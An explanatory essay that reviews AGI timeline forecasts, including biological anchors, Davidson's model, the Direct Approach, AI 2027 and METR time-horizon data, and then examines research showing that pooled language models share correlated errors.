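Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* defines AGI as AI that can do virtually all the cognitive tasks a person can. Cotra used a single threshold, but Davidson models the path to AGI by tracking the rising share of tasks that AI can do, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. In his model, AI that can do some research tasks helps develop better chips and algorithms, and clearly useful AI attracts more investment, so growth speeds up before AGI arrives.

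Davidson kept the idea of effective compute and a very large training requirement. He also used an estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain to calculate that running its equivalent would cost about $10 an hour. Alexander reports that feedback from AI research moved the median from 2053 to 2043. But the model still started from slow growth, so its rough agreement with Cotra's was not evidence for that growth rate.

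In 2025 John Crox updated Davidson's model, which then predicted AGI in about 2030. The update used Epoch AI's measured growth rates, and it also cut the computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, on the assumption that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Alexander attributes the new date to the growth rates, but faster growth alone moved it only from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change depends on a guess about what AI could do in 2024, and a modest change in that guess would shift the date again.

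Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in 2023, made a bigger break with Cotra by dropping the brain altogether. Epoch AI asks how good a model must be before a human judge would need a very long text to tell its scientific writing from an expert's. In the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, L − E is the difference between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss. An ideal judge who reads the model's text gains roughly that much evidence per token, and needs about 2.3/(L − E) tokens to reach odds of ten to one. Epoch AI's staff guessed that human judges need about 53 times as many tokens as an ideal one. They also guessed that AI becomes transformative when a human judge needs about 21,000 tokens, the length of three or four papers. Those two guesses imply

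L − E = 53 × 2.3 / 21,000 = 0.006

The scaling law then gives the cheapest training run that reaches this target.

The Direct Approach used constants from Hoffmann's third fit, which Besiroglu and colleagues later found to be faulty. (Besiroglu had also helped develop the Direct Approach.) Correcting the constants lowers the compute needed to reach the target from nearly 10³⁴ FLOP to less than 10³² FLOP, a reduction of more than a hundredfold. Because the method gives an upper bound, Epoch AI then moves its estimates closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, which reduces the effect of the error. The remaining error makes the estimated date roughly one and a half to three years too late, depending on the growth rate.

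Epoch AI allowed for uncertainty in the constants, but very unevenly. It gave B, for example, a value of 411 with a standard deviation of 25, so the corrected value of 2,085 is 67 standard deviations away. The exponents had wider ranges, and the corrected value of β is within two standard deviations of the original. Changes in the exponents affect the requirement much more than changes in B.

The Direct Approach also followed Cotra in estimating algorithmic progress from image classifiers. Epoch AI used a newer study, which found a 2.5-fold gain each year, with an 80% interval from 1.8 to 6.0. It then multiplied the growth rate by a factor from a staff poll to allow for the difference between image recognition and transformative AI. The poll's central estimate was about two-thirds, which implies that algorithms improve about twofold a year. Cotra had also lowered the rate, but by a different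 amount.

| | Biological anchors | Davidson's model | Direct Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training requirement | Six comparisons with biology | A very large requirement, with a range of partial automation below it | A scaling law and guesses about human judges |
| Growth in effective compute | Set in advance | Speeds up as AI does research | Set in advance, with a range for each trend |
| Assumes better algorithms multiply the value of computation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

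An early version of the Direct Approach had a median of 2036, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Epoch AI revised the model several times, including a change in October 2023 to its estimates of spending growth and algorithmic progress, and the published median is now 2029. That is more than twenty years earlier than Cotra's median, but the two models can still share an error.

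### The critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the AI safety organisation MIRI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy in completely different ways. He saw no reason to think they use computation in similar ways. If we understand neither how the brain computes nor how the first AGI will, he argued, we can't learn much about AGI timelines by comparing the two.

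Yudkowsky's second objection was that new algorithms do more than reduce the computation needed for what old ones could already do. If Cotra's trend held for the past, he argued, the algorithms of 2006 should have been able to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program from a decade later, which seems absurd. The researcher Mark Xu replied that each algorithm works well only up to a certain amount of computation, and that new algorithms mainly allow progress to continue beyond it. This would explain why the overall trend can be smooth even though old algorithms stop improving. Vanessa Kosoy, who had raised an objection similar to Yudkowsky's, found it suspicious that one smooth relation should hold across such different algorithms.

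Carl Shulman gave the strongest defence of Cotra's focus on computation. He noted that computation had grown by many orders of magnitude while human research effort had grown by only a few, which made computation the natural place for a forecaster to start. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of Yudkowsky's criticism targeted assumptions the report explicitly did not make.

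Yudkowsky also cited a precedent, saying that Hans Moravec had predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010. Other researchers disputed this reading. Moravec had expected a powerful enough supercomputer before 2010, but he wrote of "human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028.

Yudkowsky expected AGI sooner than Cotra did because he thought researchers would find a new approach before the existing one succeeded. Alexander considers him right that Cotra's timeline was too long but, so far, wrong about the reason. By early 2026, no such approach had appeared, and the existing one was progressing much faster than Cotra had predicted.

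The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist came closer to the actual fault. His main complaint was that the model was an elaborate way of assuming that computation would keep getting cheaper. He added in passing that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers, and that readers should trust her dates even less for that reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who later headed the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had two more years of data and predicted faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. He also thought the model was overconfident because it gave important trends fixed values instead of ranges. His *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* put the most likely period at 2025 to 2040.

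Hobbhahn's point about fixed values is the most useful of these criticisms for anyone building such a model. Cotra spread her uncertainty over requirements that differed by many orders of magnitude, but she used a fixed growth rate. If growth could be anywhere from 2.5-fold to 10.7-fold a year, closing a gap of 12 orders of magnitude could take anywhere from 12 to 30 years, and a fixed rate leaves out that range. As a result, the model gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as the one many forecasters had come to favour by 2026.

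Reviewers also disagreed about whether to combine several frameworks at all. David Roodman, an economist who reviewed an early draft, objected to its "ecumenical" mixing of approaches in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*. A commenter on Cotra's announcement instead criticized her readers for averaging her date with dates from other methods. The commenter compared her framework to climate models and wrote that everyone should derive a forecast from some version of it. If every forecaster had done so and kept the default trends, their dates would have agreed closely and all been too late.

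### How much of the framework survives

Alexander argues that Cotra's framework was sound and that one bad input made its result wrong. The evidence for this is fairly good. Progress since 2020 has come largely from more computation, as she expected, and researchers have been able to express improvements in algorithms as multiples of computation. With corrected growth rates, her approach produces dates close to those that many forecasters now give.

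The anchors are harder to judge. By early 2026, AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds and were approaching tasks that take a day. Alexander cites a guess by other forecasters that AI will need to handle tasks lasting weeks or months before it can greatly speed up its own development. If so, all three of Cotra's horizons were off by at least a factor of ten. Alexander finds that this hardly affects the result, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out and the average lies near the most plausible one. He allows that this may have been "just good luck", and it probably was in part, since nothing guaranteed that the anchors' errors would cancel.

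The claim that only one input was wrong is also a little too generous, since the update that produced 2030 needed a much lower training requirement as well as faster growth. Alexander notes that 2030 fits current opinion, but much of that opinion draws on the same measurements of spending, hardware and algorithms. If progress in algorithms is much slower than threefold a year, the corrected model's date and many of the forecasts that agree with it will be too early.

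## Agreement among AI forecasters, surveys and trend models

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky argued that people should take the prospect of transformative AI this century seriously because several quite different approaches supported it. He drew on a survey of AI researchers, Cotra's biological anchors, studies of long-run economic growth, and a report in which Tom Davidson estimated the odds almost entirely from how long people had tried and failed to build such AI. Karnofsky himself estimated a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100.

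The approaches used different information, so their agreement was some evidence, but they agreed on less than it may seem. The survey and Cotra's model both gave roughly even odds by the 2050s or 2060. Davidson's method gave about a 20% chance by 2100, compared with 78% in Cotra's model. All of them supported the claim that transformative AI this century was more than a remote possibility, but support for a date near the middle of the century was much weaker.

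Three years later, Zershaaneh Qureshi reviewed surveys, tournaments, models and personal predictions in Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI*. Most of the recent median estimates were 10 to 40 years away. Qureshi found this agreement notable because the dates could have been spread over centuries, but warned that many of the forecasts assumed more computation would keep making AI more capable.

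Qureshi also warned of information cascades, in which people adopt a view because others hold it. Members of the public, for example, may have taken their dates from AI executives or from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Qureshi could not tell which forecasts were copied, because a copied date looks the same as one reached independently.

### Testing Platt's law

Another reason for doubt is Platt's law, the observation that people always forecast advanced AI about 30 years ahead. Yudkowsky cited it against Cotra, whose median forecast was 32 years away. If the law holds, forecasts depend on a habit of mind and contain almost no information about the technology.

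The law implies that the median date moves one year later each year. Qureshi's review has enough dated medians to check this. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the earliest of the surveys below, and AI Impacts ran three of the others.

| Forecast | Year made | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's survey | 2012–13 | 2040 | 27 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
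| Survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | 2068 | 50 |
| Survey by Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| Cotra's model | 2020 | 2052 | 32 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| Metaculus users | 2024 | 2031 | 7 |

The law fits the forecasts badly. It implies that the AI Impacts median should have moved seven years later between 2016 and 2023, but the median moved 14 years earlier. Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI for 2029 fit the law, but in 2024 he was still predicting 2029. Just over a third of the medians that Qureshi collected lie 20 to 40 years ahead, which is a weak pattern. We can't tell from these figures whether the law held before 2012.

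Forecasters evidently respond to events, but that doesn't make their dates accurate. The wording of a question can affect their answers more than anything they know. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and also asked the same about every *occupation*. The median answers differed by more than 60 years. Two surveys that use the same wording share its effect, so their agreement is weak evidence that either date is right.

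### What forecasters expected by 2025

The 2022 tournament is one of the few records of AI forecasts whose target dates have since passed. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists for it. The two groups disagreed sharply about AGI. The median superforecaster gave it a 1% chance by 2030 and 21% by 2050, while the median AI specialist gave 9% and 46%.

The tournament also included questions about the near future. One was when an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The median superforecaster expected this in 2035 and the median AI specialist in 2030. It happened in July 2025. Three other questions were about the best AI scores by mid-2025 on standard tests of mathematics (MATH), academic knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY). The table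 gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions, so the outcomes fell outside the range between their 2022 forecasts, beyond those of the more optimistic group. All the participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT's release, and apparently all expected slower progress than occurred.

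The specialists did better, and multiplying the ratios in the four rows favours them by about 65 to 1. But that figure assumes the questions are independent, and they aren't, because rapid general progress in language models raised all the scores. Like fifty state forecasts in one election, four AI questions over the same three years provide little more evidence than one or two independent questions would.

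### AI 2027's two methods

In April 2025 a small group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Most of its authors had later median forecasts. According to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median was close to the scenario's timeline when the writing began. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case.

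Two of the group's forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. The term means an AI that does the coding for AI research about 30 times faster and more cheaply than a person. Both of their methods used data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate.

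The simpler method extends the trend in the time horizon until it reaches the level of a superhuman coder. In early 2025 the best system had a horizon of about 15 minutes at an 80% success rate, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this was doubling every 4.5 months. They gave similar weight to two curves. In one, the doubling time stays constant. In the other, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so that n doublings take

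4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months of work, while Lifland thought it would need a horizon of ten years of work. The waits below are based on a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Horizon required | Doublings | Wait with a constant doubling time | Wait if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
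| 10 years of work | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Any length at all | No limit | No limit | 45 months at most |

On the accelerating curve, an 80-fold disagreement about the requirement changes the date by only eight months. Cotra's dates were similarly insensitive to the requirement.

Lifland and Jurkovic preferred their second method, "benchmarks and gaps". They first estimated when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, METR's set of problems in AI research engineering. They then extended the time horizon to a lower threshold than before and added estimates of how long it would take to close the remaining gaps between a benchmark and real work, such as handling much larger bodies of code. The middle estimates for these further steps totaled about two years.

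Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods both use METR's time horizons and allow for the same accelerating curve. In both, they also moved the dates earlier because they assumed AI would increasingly speed up AI research. They chose most of the inputs themselves. If METR's tasks are a poor guide to real research, both methods are wrong, so getting similar dates from the two adds little support to either.

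### The critique and the reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the forecast and its code. titotal mainly objected to the accelerating curve, which reaches an infinite time horizon after 45 months whatever the starting horizon. Someone else had already rerun the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and it still gave a median of 2035. titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. They matched the data about equally well, but by 2030 one gave a time horizon of a few months and the other, which had AI 2027's form, had reached infinity.

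The write-up of the second method described a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that Lifland and Jurkovic had chosen by judgement, which differed considerably from the fitted dates. A reader could easily have mistaken the benchmark data for an independent check on the forecasters' opinions, when the data had only informed them.

Another critic accused the forecasters of double counting. METR's time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 but every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, and Lifland and Jurkovic cited the faster doubling as one reason to expect an accelerating curve. They also assumed that AI was already speeding up research. If AI assistance had caused the recent acceleration, the forecast included its effect twice, once in the shape of the curve and again in the adjustment for faster research.

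Lifland replied that these were separate effects and that a forecast should include both. He also had an argument for the curve that didn't depend on METR's data. Later doublings should be easier, he argued, because a person who can do a week-long project may need few extra skills to do a year-long one. The charge of double counting seems right about the recent speed-up, but it doesn't apply to this second argument. titotal doubted that argument too, because AI systems learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects.

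Kokotajlo and Lifland conceded several mistakes, dropped one of their arguments for the curve and paid titotal $500, but they still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. They argued that no one could forecast AGI without guessing at important quantities, and that publishing the guesses at least let others examine them. That is a fair defence of publishing the model, but a weaker one of treating its output as support for their views, since the same people supplied both. The modelling did affect Kokotajlo's views, though. He said that the scenario's date came from his own median, and that the later modelling helped move that median back a year.

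### New evidence in 2026

The group replaced its model at the end of 2025 and began forecasting an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved these medians to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Most of the reasons concerned METR's time horizon, which was growing faster than the two had assumed. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him.

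By August the group wanted evidence that did not depend on the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two measures, the speed-up AI gives software engineers at AI companies and the leading company's revenue. A simplified version of the productivity method uses three of Kokotajlo's estimates: AI doubled engineers' speed, the gain beyond normal speed was doubling every five months, and an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028. If AI made engineers only 1.04 times as fast, which he considered about the lowest plausible figure, the same calculation would lead to 2030.

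Kokotajlo was struck that "all three AC extrapolation methods gave basically the same answer, independently", and became somewhat more confident in his forecast. The measurements differ in kind, since METR times people on test tasks, companies survey their staff, and customers pay for products. They can also disagree. Second Thoughts, a blog on AI progress, reported that at the group's first check on AI 2027, productivity gains were only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that date, while revenue was 80%.

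The agreement is therefore good evidence that AI had become much better at coding, and that METR's results were not a peculiarity of its tests. It is weaker evidence about when an automated coder will arrive. Each method estimates only how much effective compute an automated coder will need, and the model then converts these estimates into dates using the same forecast of effective compute. As in Cotra's model, an error in that forecast would move all the dates together.

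The three methods also rely on the same forecasters. Lifland and his colleagues acknowledged that they might have chosen inputs that favoured their existing views. They tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results, but Lifland had already seen the simplified productivity model's output when he chose his.

Less than three months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. The three methods had agreed with one another, but in August even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

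In the November update, all the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They again used several methods. Most of the simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their main model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gave February 2027. Much of the evidence comes from one company, Anthropic. METR used Anthropic's internal data and staff surveys, and another extrapolation used Anthropic's published chart of how much of its research AI performs.

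METR's estimate is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold when models from other companies are included. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a twofold speed-up is 1.7-fold, and 80% of a 1.4-fold speed-up is 1.3-fold. Outsiders can't easily tell which estimate is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

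### Why forecasters moved together

Forecasters have tended to revise their dates in the same direction at around the same time. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the users of Metaculus all moved their dates later during 2025. Between January and April 2026, well-known forecasters who revised a published date generally moved it earlier. Shared information, imitation and shared error could each produce this pattern.

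The reasons people gave suggest that shared new information explains much of the agreement. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) moved towards later dates because progress that year had not been unusually fast, and judged it unlikely that AI could do month-long tasks reliably by the start of 2028. The AI Futures Project cited the rapid growth of the time horizon and the sharp rise in coding agents' popularity in early 2026. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's report had moved many people towards shorter timelines. Ten people can reasonably revise their forecasts after reading the same report, but their revisions give a reader no evidence beyond what was in the report.

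Forecasters also do some imitating, and are often open about it. Staff surveys at Anthropic implied that the productivity gain was doubling about every three and a half months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who thought growth was slower. The April update gave a little weight to AI company researchers who expected automation soon. If imitation were the main cause, the forecasts should have converged, but Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for an automated coder stayed about two years apart when both moved earlier in April.

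All of this is compatible with the forecasters sharing an error. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a clear test of success, and much real research has neither. If the time horizon overstates what AI can do in a laboratory, forecasters who respond sensibly to each new measurement will all shift their forecasts to dates that are too early, and nobody will be able to tell from their different reactions that the measurement is misleading.

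### Where forecasts stand at the end of 2026

The dates are now much further apart than Qureshi's review might suggest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a large panel surveyed in April and May.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on the panel | AI on sale that beats 90th-percentile professionals at 90% or more of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2050 |
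| Superforecasters on the panel | The same | Median 2047 |
| AI Futures Project, November | AI researchers that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human ones | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November | AI better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The last milestone requires a more capable AI than the panel's definition does, yet the AI Futures Project expects it about twenty years sooner, so different definitions can't explain the gap. Some of the difference arises because the panel answered before METR's report, and some because the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The panel was also asked when most of its members would agree that AGI exists, which may take longer than building it.

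The panel's medians are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving moves from 2050 to about 2057.

The panel also forecast the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that METR would measure by the end of 2026. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The superforecasters' median would be right only if the horizon grew by no more than 13% in the rest of the year. METR has since described rapid improvement, so all three medians were almost certainly too low, as both groups' forecasts in the 2022 tournament had been.

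The same result also tests AI 2027's curves. Starting from 15 minutes in April 2025, METR's long-run trend of a doubling every seven months gives 0.9 hours by May 2026. AI 2027's constant doubling time gives 1.9 hours and its accelerating curve gives 2.4 hours, before any allowance for faster research. The measured horizon was longer than all three, though METR had since revised its set of tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic were therefore right to expect faster growth than the long-run trend, but their two curves are too close together for this result to favour either.

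Their most aggressive settings did worse. By titotal's calculation, Jurkovic's middle estimates for the accelerating curve, which included faster research, put superhuman coders in mid-2026. That would have required a horizon of about 250 hours when the measured horizon was about three hours. The scenario as a whole has also run ahead of events on most measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put actual progress at 65% of the scenario's pace and later raised this to about 75%. But METR's November estimate would put AI's contribution to research speed five months ahead of the scenario.

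Future checks may be less clear. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Jurkovic is one of the contributors, so the people who produce these measurements now overlap with those who forecast from them.

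## Pooling answers from several language models

Assembling a panel of human forecasters takes time and money, but anyone can ask a dozen AI models a question in a few minutes. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which the median forecast of 12 language models did about as well as that of 925 people, though on only 31 questions. People also ask one model the same question many times, since a model chooses its words partly at random and its answers vary. With either method, they hope that the mistakes will cancel. On some reasoning problems, the most common of one model's answers is right more often than a single answer.

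### Thirty copies of one model

Fortuna and Bertalanič, in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much of the error actually cancels. They used 529 questions that call for rough estimates, such as how much coffee the people at a conference drink. Fifteen open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, gave 2.51 million answers in teams of 2 to 30 copies, before any copy saw another's answer. The error of an answer is the number of orders of magnitude by which it misses the truth, and it has two parts:

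error = the model's average error on that question + the remainder for that answer

If the true value is 1 million and five copies of a language model answer 25, 30, 32, 35 and 40 million, the shared error is a factor of 32, and averaging the answers does not reduce it.

In the median model, the shared part accounted for 90.6% of the variance in errors across questions. By the formula for the effective number of estimates, thirty copies were equivalent to 1.10 independent answers. Using thirty copies instead of one reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, and by 5.4% at most. Fortuna and Bertalanič also simulated answers with errors of the same size that were equally likely to fall above or below the truth on each question. Averaging thirty of those would have reduced the error by 74–79%.

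The copies weren't influencing each other, and the remaining errors of two copies are uncorrelated once the model's average error on a question is subtracted. More copies give a more precise estimate of the model's typical answer, which is often far from the truth. Single answers were off by more than a factor of 100 on 30% to 63% of the questions, depending on the model.

All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, typically switching at around 2 million. But this trend explained only 17% of the shared part of the error in the median model, so correcting for it would leave most of the error in place. Making the copies more varied didn't help much either. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the randomness setting of four models, the spread of answers more than quadrupled, but the error of a team of ten copies changed by about 1% at most.

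### What debate changes

In a second stage, the copies in each team saw one another's answers and revised their own twice. In teams of five, the spread fell by 93%. The middle half of a team's answers typically covered a factor of 1.6 before the revisions and 1.03 afterwards. The shared error stayed at 2.64 orders of magnitude, a factor of more than 400. Anyone who judged the answers by their agreement would have become much more confident in them, even though they were no more accurate.

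Averaging and debate together produced an error 2.1% lower than a single copy's, at fifteen times the cost. In further runs, copies that revised their answers without seeing any others improved at least as much, so the small gain probably came from having another try. Because of a software fault, some copies saw a misread version of a teammate's answer, but excluding the affected teams (22.5% of the total) did not change these results.

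The fault was more common in teams of different models, and Fortuna and Bertalanič draw no conclusion about debate among such models. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites a study in which discussion improved the accuracy of groups of different models but not of groups of copies of the same model. That study did not measure whether the different models made different errors before the discussion.

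### Different models make similar mistakes

The errors in single answers from two different models correlated at 0.59, so thirty answers from thirty such models would be worth only 1.65 independent ones. Mixing models helped more than adding copies of the same model. A team of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than the average for teams made up of copies of just one of those models. Yet none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

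The study's data don't show why the models err together. The models may have learned the same misconceptions from similar text, or the wording of some questions may mislead any reader. The answer key may also be wrong, in which case models that agree on the right answer all count as mistaken. An audit flagged 29 questions where the models agreed with each other but not with the key. Four of these had a value that could be checked independently, and the models were right on all four. Removing all 29 changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%, so a faulty key is not the main cause. The correlations don't distinguish between the other two explanations, because both predict that models will miss the same questions in the same direction.

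The results also apply only to small and medium models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models had little room to write out their reasoning, and any special reasoning mode was switched off. Larger models might make fewer mistakes in common, but most of the evidence suggests they make more.

### More accurate models err more alike

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. In one collection of 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% that would be expected if they picked wrong options at random. In a second collection, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

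More accurate models agreed considerably more often on wrong answers. In the regression Kim and colleagues fitted to the first collection, two models of average accuracy from different companies would choose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. The figure rises to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company adds only two percentage points.

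Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are each right on 90% of questions with four options, independent errors would make them agree on 81.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is 0.46. The full version of the measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests.

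Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity between models on harder questions. They were checking the objection that accurate models miss only the hard questions, which may have one especially tempting wrong answer. They leave the cause of the similarity open.

### Results from leading models in 2026

*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, which measured the errors of small models acting as judges, also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, xAI's Grok 4.5 and three of Google's Gemini models. Each judge had to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs.

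| Panel | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All six and the five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

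GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, but they were equivalent to fewer independent judges than the five small models were. Adjusting for how hard the pairs were for the small models barely changed the correlations among the leading models. The panel of eleven had the highest effective number of independent judges, because the small models' mistakes were only weakly related to the leading models' mistakes. It was less accurate than the panel of three, however, so *Agreement Overstates Evidence* gives no reason to choose a panel by its effective number alone.

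Copies of a strong model can also be more redundant than copies of a weak one. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a model each had to work out what a teammate believed. GPT-5.4-mini misjudged 32% of the beliefs, and the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 misjudged only 11%. All three copies misread the same teammate 16% of the time for GPT-5.4-mini and 9% for Opus 5.5. If the copies' errors had been independent, those rates would have been 3.4% and 0.15%. Three copies were equivalent to 1.64 independent observers for GPT-5.4-mini and 1.11 for Opus 5.5.

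Choosing models from different families doesn't reliably prevent shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, pairing models across families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 when the researchers read each model's verdict from its internal activity. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the researchers read the verdicts another way. That share depends on both the correlation and how often each model is wrong.

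Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole panel fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, from small ones to the leading ones of the time. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, so no vote among them could have got those problems right. This shared failure rate of 5.2% was about two and a half times the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs. That ratio is rough because it rests on only 17 problems.

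Each model's accuracy and the correlation between each pair's errors are not enough to determine how accurate a majority vote will be. For example, three models answer four yes-or-no questions, and each gets two wrong. In one case, all three miss the first question, and each misses a different one of the remaining three. In another case, all three get the first question right, and a different pair of models misses each of the remaining three. The correlation between any two models' errors is zero in both cases, but the majority vote gets three questions right in the first case and only one in the second.

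### When averaging helps

An average has one guaranteed advantage. For forecasts of a yes-or-no event, with the outcome written as 1 or 0,

squared error of the average = average squared error of the forecasts − their average squared distance from the average

If two models give an event chances of 60% and 80% and it happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The average forecast, 70%, has a squared error of 0.09. In general, the average forecast's squared error is never higher than the average of the members' squared errors, and the difference grows as the members disagree more. It can easily be higher than the best member's error, as it is here.

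This explains much of pooling's mixed record. On questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%. Models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a tournament for predicting the success of new ventures, an average of 20 models and an average of the top three both did worse than the best single model. These comparisons are a little unfair to pooling, because the researchers knew which model was best only after seeing the results. Someone choosing a model beforehand could easily have picked a worse one.

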